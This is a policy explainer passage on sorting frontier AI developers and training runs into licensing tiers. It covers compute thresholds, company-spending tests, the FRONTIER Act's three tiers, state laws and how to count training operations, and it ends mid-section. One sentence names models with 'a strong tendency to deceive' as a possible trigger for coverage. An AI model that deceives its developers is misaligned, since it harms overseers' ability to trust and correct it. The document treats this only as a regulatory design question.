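# How to Assign AI Developers and Training Runs to Licensing Tiers

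## What a licensing tier is and what has to be sorted

A licence is a government's permission to do something that the law would otherwise forbid. Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks all need one. They generally have to get permission before starting, report to a regulator periodically and follow safety rules. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed licensing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. These models can write, program and answer questions in many fields.

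A licensing tier is a class of developers, models or training runs that carry the same legal duties. The bottom tier might carry no duties, while the top tier might require a company to get a regulator's approval before it starts training. Someone therefore has to decide which tier each company or planned training run falls into.

As of December 2026 no international licensing regime for AI exists, though *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to align and monitor national rules. The European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes from the amount of computation used to train them. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that requires transparency, safety frameworks and incident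 reports from developers of the most powerful models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). Three bills in the US Congress would each create a regulator with power to block dangerous models, but none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one of them, the MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime.

None of the four enacted laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, so strictly they are not licensing laws. They are relevant here because their drafters had to define who falls into which class.

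### How a frontier model comes to exist

A model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection in a neural network, and anyone who has the full list can run and alter the model. During training, the model processes examples while an algorithm measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI development as a series of stages that often overlap. After collecting and cleaning data, the developer pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. Pre-training is the first large training run and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces an unrefined base model with broad knowledge.

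Post-training follows, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for outputs that human raters approve or that pass an automatic check, such as a check of a sum or a piece of code. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then build a product around the model by adding a chat window, web access, filters against harmful requests, or software that lets it carry out long tasks as an agent.

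The developer's own staff may use the model well before any customer does. The *International AI Safety Report* counts this internal use among the main gaps in public knowledge. To release the model, the developer can offer it as a service, keeping the weights on machines it controls, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer can change or withdraw a service, but it cannot recall weights once people have copied them.

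Two techniques complicate this sequence. The first is distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student gains abilities of the teacher at much lower cost, and researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. The second is using more inference compute, the operations a finished model uses to produce its answers. "Reasoning" models work through many intermediate steps before they reply, which lets them solve harder problems. Both techniques can make a model more capable without a larger pre-training run, which is a problem for any rule based only on the size of that run.

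### Measuring the size of a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares it to an abacus, where compute is roughly the number of times the beads move.

The frontier AI laws compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* count total FLOP, whereas chip makers advertise FLOP per second. The two are easy to mix up, and the CSIS comparison itself expands the laws' unit as operations "per second". Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, connect the two with the example of an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week of continuous use.

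Numbers this large are written as powers of ten, and each step up in the exponent means ten times as much computation. Belfield puts GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4, from 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold increase. A single A100 running at its full rated speed would take about ten weeks to do the computation for GPT-2 and about 2,000 years for GPT-4. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take it about 10,000 years. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above that level as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

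Training runs that use more compute cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $7 million, and for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million. They assumed a favourable price and left out staff, experiments and failed attempts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

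### Where a licence could apply

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) identifies two stages at which a government could require a licence: before a company develops a frontier model, and before it deploys one widely. Licensing at deployment is the more familiar design. Just as a drug company may not sell a medicine until the medicine has passed the required tests, a frontier developer would have to show that a model met safety standards before the public could use it.

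They doubt that this would be enough. A thief could steal the weights before release, or an employee could leak them. Staff and hired testers use models long before launch, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some developers may never release a model to the public, preferring to keep it in-house and sell what it produces. A licence for development could deal with these cases by requiring, for example, strong security and a risk assessment before the training run begins. There are precedents in the United States, where an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspection.

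Belfield sets the idea out in stages. Companies would at first only notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later they would submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, much as nuclear plant operators do, and eventually they might need the regulator's approval to start. A second decision, which Belfield calls release gate regulation, would come after training and rest on independent tests of the finished model. Hashim and colleagues describe an intermediate check in the draft SAFE AI Act, another of the bills before Congress, under which government evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as external.

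The law may require a classification before a training run, after training, or after release, and different facts are available at each point. Before the run, there is only a plan that sets out the number of chips, the amount of data and the model's design. Test results are available after training, but the number of users is known only after release. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that a rule covering development should use features of the planned process, because in 2023 they knew of no rigorous method for predicting whether a planned model would be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* still describes some new capabilities as emerging unpredictably. A classification made before training could therefore stop a dangerous run from starting, but it has to rely on the most indirect evidence.

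### Why a regime has tiers

If a government put every developer through the full licensing procedure, it would spend most of its effort on models that pose little danger. University groups and start-ups would face the same paperwork as the largest companies. Anderljung and colleagues warn that poorly targeted rules could burden safety research and add to the power of established firms. But a government that examined no developers would learn of a dangerous model from a company's public announcement or after an accident.

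Tiers are the usual compromise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI bill, bases them on the principle that a company's duties should match the risk it creates. It cites precedents from other fields. The Federal Reserve applies extra scrutiny to US banks with at least $250 billion in assets, while businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. The principle has bipartisan support. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican, backed the original version of the federal FRONTIER Act, arguing that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

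Each tier needs a criterion, meaning a property such as training compute or number of users, and a threshold, the value of that property at which the higher tier begins. Because risk mostly rises gradually, any threshold will put some risky actors in too low a tier, which makes the rule under-inclusive in legal terms, and some harmless ones in too high a tier, which makes it over-inclusive. A badly chosen criterion can make both errors worse. The *California Report* points out that a law based on company size could miss a small firm with an influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek was, and cover a very large company from another industry that was only trying AI out.

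For a given criterion, moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The two errors differ in how much harm they do and how easy they are to notice. A harmless developer in too high a tier loses time and money and has every reason to complain, whereas a risky developer in too low a tier has no such reason, so the regulator may not find out until something goes wrong. This is a reason to lean towards over-inclusion, but only if the duties are light. Heim and Koessler likewise recommend pairing crude measures of risk with light duties that a regulator can later lift, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and reserving burdensome, lasting restrictions for cases with better evidence.

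It also matters whether models are included or excluded by default. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops held in 2023, describe how a law can start from a narrow definition and use extra criteria to bring in more models, or start from a broad definition and let companies earn exemptions. With a narrow definition, the regulator has to spot what was missed, while with a broad one, the developer has to show that its model should be exempt.

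### Five tests for a criterion

Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute useful to regulators, and the *California Report* raises three practical questions about any threshold. Together, these yield five tests that apply to every criterion.

The first is whether the value is available before the run ends. Companies estimate training compute in advance because they have to budget for it. Test results come later, and figures on use come later still. This timing limits what the law can usefully require. For example, a duty to handle training data in a certain way is of little use if the developer learns only after release that the duty applied. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says legislators have relied on compute, despite its faults, mainly because it lets them flag models in advance.

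A criterion should also be linked to risk. Compute is linked to it indirectly, because more compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous. Every step has exceptions, and the last depends heavily on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

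Third, the value should be easy to measure, and people should agree on how to measure it. The *California Report* warns that without that agreement, a law can stall while the parties argue over method.

The fourth test is how hard the criterion is to game. US rules require financial institutions to report transactions above $10,000, and many customers respond by splitting a large payment into several small ones. Toner and Fist warn that a developer might do something similar when accounting for a training run. Heim and Koessler think a score on a particular benchmark is even easier to manipulate, because a company could lower it without making the model much less capable, whereas actually cutting compute generally reduces capability.

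Last, an outsider should be able to check the value. The *California Report* mentions an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and as a result few complied. Some criteria are much easier to check than others. A data centre's owner can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model, and an independent laboratory with access can repeat a safety test, but the size of a training dataset may be impossible to confirm from outside.

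The remaining feature Heim and Koessler identify is that compute rises with a developer's spending, so sorting by compute spares small firms the duties. This is more relevant to who can afford the duties than to whether developers and training runs are placed in the right tiers.

The tests often conflict, especially the second and third. Compute is easy to estimate early on, but it is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, and more informative evaluation results don't exist until there is a model to evaluate.

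## Choosing what to classify: the run, the model or the company

Legislators have to decide whether to classify training runs, models or companies before they can set a threshold, because different criteria apply to each. Training compute is a property of a training run, a safety test score is a property of a finished model, and revenue is a property of a company. Runs, models and companies also do not correspond one to one. One company trains many models, a model may come out of several runs, and it can pass to companies that had no part in training it.

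They can also use one thing to decide who is in scope and put the duties on another. Under most US frontier AI laws and bills, a single large training run brings a company into scope, and the company's duties then extend well beyond that run.

### Four kinds of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds by what they measure and gives a precedent for each kind from existing law. Developer-level thresholds use facts about the company, such as its revenue or headcount. US workplace safety rules, for example, exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. Cost-level thresholds use the resources that go into a model, mainly compute or money. The report compares them to the Clean Air Act, which requires a permit for a chemical plant that emits, or could emit, at least 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year.

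Model-level thresholds depend on the properties of the finished model, such as how well it finds software vulnerabilities. They resemble the US limit on lead in children's products, which a laboratory checks by testing the toy. Impact-level thresholds depend on what happens after release. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These thresholds can also depend on how a model is used, since screening job applicants affects people's lives more than suggesting recipes.

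The report advises policymakers to start from the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. If it wants to stop people misusing a model for cyberattacks, it should look at the model's results on tests of that ability. If it is worried about the effects of a widely used model failing, it should look at how many people and organisations depend on the model.

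Legislators have often used training compute as a single proxy for capability, misuse and wider harm. The report accepts compute as an easy first filter but advises against using it alone. It also cautions against general measures of company size. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could all count as fairly small companies by headcount, although they are among the most important developers. This concern doesn't rule out an AI-specific measure of company size.

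### The case for sorting companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a fact about the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, should trigger a law's duties. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on this research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It counts only work on general-purpose models, so a bank's spending on fraud-detection software would not count. They estimate that five to ten US firms work at the frontier.

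Their main example is OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of compute to train. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before it answered, rather than using far more compute than it had for GPT-4, as many people had expected. o1 outperformed every other frontier model, especially at mathematics and coding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in those two fields, but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A rule based on OpenAI's spending would have applied regardless of the model's size.

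A law that applies to each new model also has to define "new". Developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and build other software around them, and it is not obvious which of these changes produces a new model. To avoid the question, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems, and report separately when it made a decision that could add serious risk.

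Some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that has both a powerful agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge.

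Regulators could also base coverage directly on dangerous properties, such as a strong tendency to deceive. One objection is that developers would then have a reason not to look for those properties, and the public currently depends on developers' own research to learn about them. The same objection applies to any tier based on a developer's own test results.

Ball and Ramakrishnan draw a precedent from finance. US regulators approve drugs one product at a time, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Much of financial regulation applies to the institution, because a bank's products depend on how the bank behaves every day, and a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. In their view, a widely used AI system is closer to the bank's product, since attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it and its developer has to keep monitoring it.

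The o1-mini example is the most persuasive part of this case, because a serious bill would probably have missed this capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less convincing when they predict that a spending threshold would need changing much less often than a compute threshold. The leading companies do change more slowly than their models, but a fixed sum of money also becomes outdated as AI budgets grow.

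### What company size misses

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, a company that spent $1 billion and ended up with a mediocre model would still have the full set of duties. This over-inclusion is probably tolerable, since a company with that budget can afford to comply and the regulator would have only a handful of firms to deal with.

A more serious problem is that a small company could have a dangerous model, which distillation makes more likely. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, rules for the biggest spenders might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international coordination. They would support massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient, and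 maintain that the leading firms would still need their own rules because those firms will meet some risks first.

This is a strong reason for a licensing regime to include a route into the upper tiers that does not depend on company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hybrid in which training one model above 10²⁶ operations, or spending $100 million on the compute for one, would bring the whole company under the law. They consider this a possible intermediate step, though it would still have the difficulties of counting compute. A model below both thresholds would not trigger it, however dangerous the model was.

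Measuring size by revenue creates a different gap. An AI company can spend investors' money on researchers and chips for years without selling anything, so its revenue has little to do with how advanced its research is. A revenue test would put such a company in the lowest tier, even though a spending test would put it in a high one.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses compute, revenue and spending to assign companies to tiers. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A company becomes a "frontier developer", the base tier, when it trains or starts to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The two higher tiers depend on the combined finances of the company and its affiliates (companies under common control with it)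 over the previous 36 months.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, sets out the duties that would apply to each tier. Each higher tier would also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model at release; report serious safety incidents |
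| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed private body to assess its safety measures continuously |

The base test removes one of the concerns the California Report raises about company size. A supermarket chain may have large revenue and spend $1 billion on AI, but it stays outside the law unless it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Even a top-tier company's safety framework need only cover its models above that line. A small but capable model like o1-mini could therefore still fall outside the framework, even though its developer would be subject to the strictest rules.

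The bill's spending test counts the amounts a company actually paid or incurred, regardless of how it keeps its books. Suppose a developer buys $900 million of chips for training and pays $200 million in research salaries over three years. Its total is $1.1 billion, which meets the spending test for the large tier. Accountants normally treat chips as an asset and spread their cost over the years of use. If they chose six years, only $450 million of the chip cost would appear as an expense in the first three, and the company's total would be $650 million. If the test used accounting expenses instead, two companies that spent the same amount could land in different tiers because their accountants made different choices.

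The definition covers spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, but does not mention running a finished model for customers. A company that uses one data centre for both training and serving customers would have to divide the cost between them, and the split could be disputed. Because security and evaluation count, a developer that spends heavily on protecting and testing its models reaches the threshold slightly sooner than one that neglects them. The definition also covers all kinds of AI, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text counts only general-purpose models.

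To reach a higher tier, a company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test. An independent company that sold nothing would therefore stay in the base tier, even if it spent $12 billion of its investors' money in three years. If a research subsidiary of a large technology group did the same, it would reach a higher tier, because the bill would add the group's revenue to its own.

This has a larger effect than the table shows. Base-tier developers have to publish a report only when they deploy a model, which the bill defines as making it available to outsiders for purposes other than developing or testing it, so a base-tier company that used its model only in-house would never have to publish one. The duty to report catastrophic risks from internal use begins at the large tier. The company would still have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of its weights, and the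 Secretary of Commerce could order it to stop work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary would have far less information to justify that order than the bill provides about larger commercial developers.

The revenue test may be meant to spare young companies the cost of audits they cannot yet pay for out of income. It has little effect at the large tier, since most companies that spend $1 billion on AI and have a product on sale will take in $50 million over three years. It matters more at the top, where a developer that spent $15 billion and earned $4 billion would have a yearly audit but no continuous assessment. If the aim is to place developers by risk, spending is the more useful test, and a regime could use revenue to decide how much financial help a company gets with compliance.

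In a press release of 19 November 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan, a Democrat, summarised an updated bill, with the full text to follow. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, is not formally a sponsor of the new bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. The revenue and spending figures here come from the July bill and may differ in the revised one.

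### State laws and the other federal proposals

If federal law does not override state law, a company could be in one tier nationally and another in California. California's SB 53 has a base tier much like the federal bill's, for developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its upper tier is for those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows the same pattern. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the same revenue figure for developers that will have to publish safety frameworks.

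| Rule or proposal | Compute test | Money test | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Above 10²⁶ operations | At least $100 million of compute for the model | Each model |
| California SB 53, upper tier | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, upper tier | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | One year |
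| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), large | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), very large | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Previous 36 months |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | None | Spending above $1 billion on general-purpose AI research | Previous year, or planned for the current year |

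Because the laws measure over different periods, the sums are easier to compare as yearly averages. The federal bill's $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's figure. Its $5 billion averages about $1.7 billion a year, more than three times California's. On revenue alone, the state laws' upper tier therefore falls between the two higher federal tiers. A company that earned $200 million a year and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under California's law.

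California and New York have no spending test, so a company with capital but no revenue stays out of their upper tier as well. But they are stricter than the federal bill on some other companies. For example, a profitable firm from another industry that trained a single model above 10²⁶ operations would immediately enter California's upper tier, even if AI was a minor part of its business.

Illinois's SB 315 also singles out large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require them to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

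The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying* describes the bill as an updated version of the draft's Commerce Department provisions. The draft would have required every large frontier developer to hire a licensed verifier, according to a Q&A from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The July FRONTIER Act limited that requirement to very large developers. By adding a third tier, the sponsors kept their most expensive requirement but applied it to fewer companies.

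A bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would set its compute threshold lower, at 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objects to the draft because he thinks it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect compute thresholds to become over-inclusive in this way as computing gets cheaper. Adding a spending test to the compute test would protect those start-ups, but it would miss a dangerous model that one of them had trained.

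The MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act differ from the FRONTIER Act mainly in what they regulate. MONITOR would require approval for each advanced model before release, so the model is the thing to classify. SAFE AI would also have the government test individual models, but it adds controls on the company. According to Hashim and colleagues, the government's AI testing centre could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources it puts into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight.

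### Matching the unit to the duty

When developers need permission to train, the training run is the natural thing to classify. The regulator has only the plan for the run to judge, since a company's revenue is a poor guide to what it is about to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to detect, so a check at release may come too late. The weakness of classifying runs is that a developer can improve a model considerably afterwards.

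Decisions about release are better made model by model, because test results exist by then and two models from the same company may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The regulator still needs a rule for updates. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model could qualify. The bill leaves the detailed criteria to the regulator, who would then have to answer Ball and Ramakrishnan's question about what counts as new.

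Audits and internal controls should apply to the company as a whole. Staff vetting, computer security and the chain of command cover all its projects, so auditing them separately for each model would repeat most of the work. Some duties make sense only at the company level. For example, a limit on how quickly capabilities may grow, such as the one in the SAFE AI draft, requires comparing each of a developer's models with its earlier ones.

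A licensing regime can place a company in one tier and its training runs and models in others. A developer in the top tier for audits could train a small model without permission, while a new company with no revenue would still need permission for a very large run.

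## Counting the compute of a training run

A threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations is useful only if two people counting the operations in the same training run would get roughly the same total. Data centres have no meter that shows this total, so developers calculate it from either the design of the model or the chips that trained it. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain how it interprets the AI Act. Deciding which operations to include is harder than calculating the total.

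### Counting from the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. The forward pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter (nearly all of a model's parameters are weights). The backward pass takes about twice as much work. Two operations plus four makes six per parameter for every token:

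training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² operations. A token counts each time the model trains on it. Another example model trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission counted about 10 trillion tokens.

The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from the detailed calculation. A developer that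 trained mainly on very long texts would need the detailed calculation.

Errors are larger for sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. If a model has 1.2 trillion parameters but uses only 100 billion for each token, multiplying by all 1.2 trillion would overstate its compute twelvefold, so the developer should enter only the active parameters. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), an earlier draft, specified this. The final guidelines offer the formula only for dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token.

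### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no information about the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

Chips run well below their advertised peak speed because they have to wait for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues put the share achieved, known as utilisation, at 20% to 60% for language models. A developer can measure its own utilisation, but outsiders usually have to guess. The Commission, for example, assumed 50% for a model that had taken 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, and arrived at 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The result would have been 2.6 × 10²³ at 20% utilisation and 7.9 × 10²³ at 60%.

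Number formats can cause an error of similar size. Chips can work with numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits typically doubles the speed. The Commission counts every operation once, whatever the format. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, does the same, on the grounds that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues add that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. The developer therefore has to use the chip's peak speed for the format it trained in. Using the speed for another format can double or halve the result.

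The hardware method counts all the work the machines did, however unusual the training technique. This is a drawback if the law excludes some of that work, because chip records do not show what each operation was for. The method also misses work done on other companies' machines, such as a rented model that writes training examples.

Experts disagree about which method to prefer. The Frontier Model Forum considers the model formula more precise and often preferable, but suggests the hardware method for a first screening. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it is simple and reveals less about a developer's design. When they compared both methods on 23 models, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

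Under this proposal, developers would report both figures, and the compute count would be their geometric mean (the square root of their product). A large gap between the figures would prompt the regulator to look for a mistake. That check is probably more useful than the averaging, because if one figure rests on the wrong chip speed, the average still contains part of the error.

### A worked count

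Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The model formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵

The developer used 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 70 days at 40% utilisation. Seventy days is about 6.05 million seconds, so the hardware formula gives:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (6.05 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁵

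The two methods give matching estimates, which put the run at less than half of a 10²⁶ threshold. But the count so far covers only pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, and developers now rely much more on other stages. Erben and colleagues mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

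This developer also uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning and 2.5 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model.

| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating synthetic data | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.03 × 10²⁶ |

The model crosses the 10²⁶ threshold only if the compute used to generate its synthetic data counts. California's SB 53 is unclear on this point because its definition refers to the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention data generation. In the EU the choice would make no difference, because pre-training alone puts the model well above 10²⁵.

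The figure for reinforcement learning also depends on whether it includes the compute used to generate training data. The model first produces many attempts at a task, and the computer then adjusts the weights. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Working out each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the weight adjustments would have missed more than 99% of the operations. Erben and colleagues would count both steps, because the moves came from the model's own state at the time and would have been of little use for training a different model.

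### What to include

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues reach the same answer on several points, though their reasons vary.

| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples | No rule | Counts only if tied to the model in training |
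| Public synthetic data | Does not count | No rule | Does not count if reusable |
| Discarded branches and failed experiments | Do not count | Discarded branches do not count | Do not count |
| Recomputation to save memory | Does not count | Does not count | No specific rule |
| Training a separate teacher model | Does not count | No rule | Does not count if the teacher stays fixed |

They differ most on synthetic data. The Commission counts the compute used to generate samples that the developer later discarded. A developer that keeps the best 10 of 100 samples had to generate all 100 to find them. Suppose the developer in the worked example kept a tenth of the samples it generated. Counting only those would cut the compute for synthetic data from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁴, and the total would fall to about 8 × 10²⁵, below the threshold.

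Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that could just as easily train another model, treating the data like a dataset written by people. They point out that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, let alone which model. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The difficulty of auditing is a good reason not to trace every public dataset to its origin. It is a weaker reason to leave out data that a developer generated itself, since the developer knows what it ran and how much compute it used.

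The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. As written, this exemption could let a developer lower its total by publishing its own dataset. The company in the worked example could bring its total back down to 7.8 × 10²⁵ this way. Giving the data to competitors would be a serious disadvantage, but a company that already favours open release might accept it to avoid a tier. A regulator could prevent this by counting the compute used to generate any of the developer's own synthetic data, whether public or not.

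There is more agreement on discarded branches, the trial versions of a model that a developer abandons. The Frontier Model Forum leaves them out because nothing from them goes directly into the final model. The Commission similarly excludes work that contributes only lessons, including failed experiments in generating data. This exclusion fits poorly with its rule on rejected samples, which requires a developer that discards most of a batch to count the whole batch. A developer could discard everything, call it a failed experiment, and count nothing. Records made at the time would help show whether it really was one.

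Recomputation saves memory by calculating the intermediate results of the forward pass again when they are needed for the backward pass, instead of storing them. Repeating the whole forward pass would add two operations per parameter to the usual six, raising the pre-training figure in the example from 4.8 × 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁵. Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude these operations because they do not make the model more capable. A developer using the hardware method has to make sure its utilisation figure excludes them too.

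The Commission also leaves out safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This seems sensible, since counting them would give a developer near a threshold a reason to test less. Erben and colleagues advise against a similar exemption for training intended to make a model safer, because such training is often hard to separate from training that makes the model more capable.

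The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations for small items if they change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. They argue that an error of this size matters little because thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it matters a good deal for a developer near a threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁶ could leave out nearly 2.4 × 10²⁵ and report about 9.6 × 10²⁵, which is below it.

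### Building on another company's model

A company often starts from weights that another company has trained. It then has to know whether the compute used to train those weights counts towards its own total.

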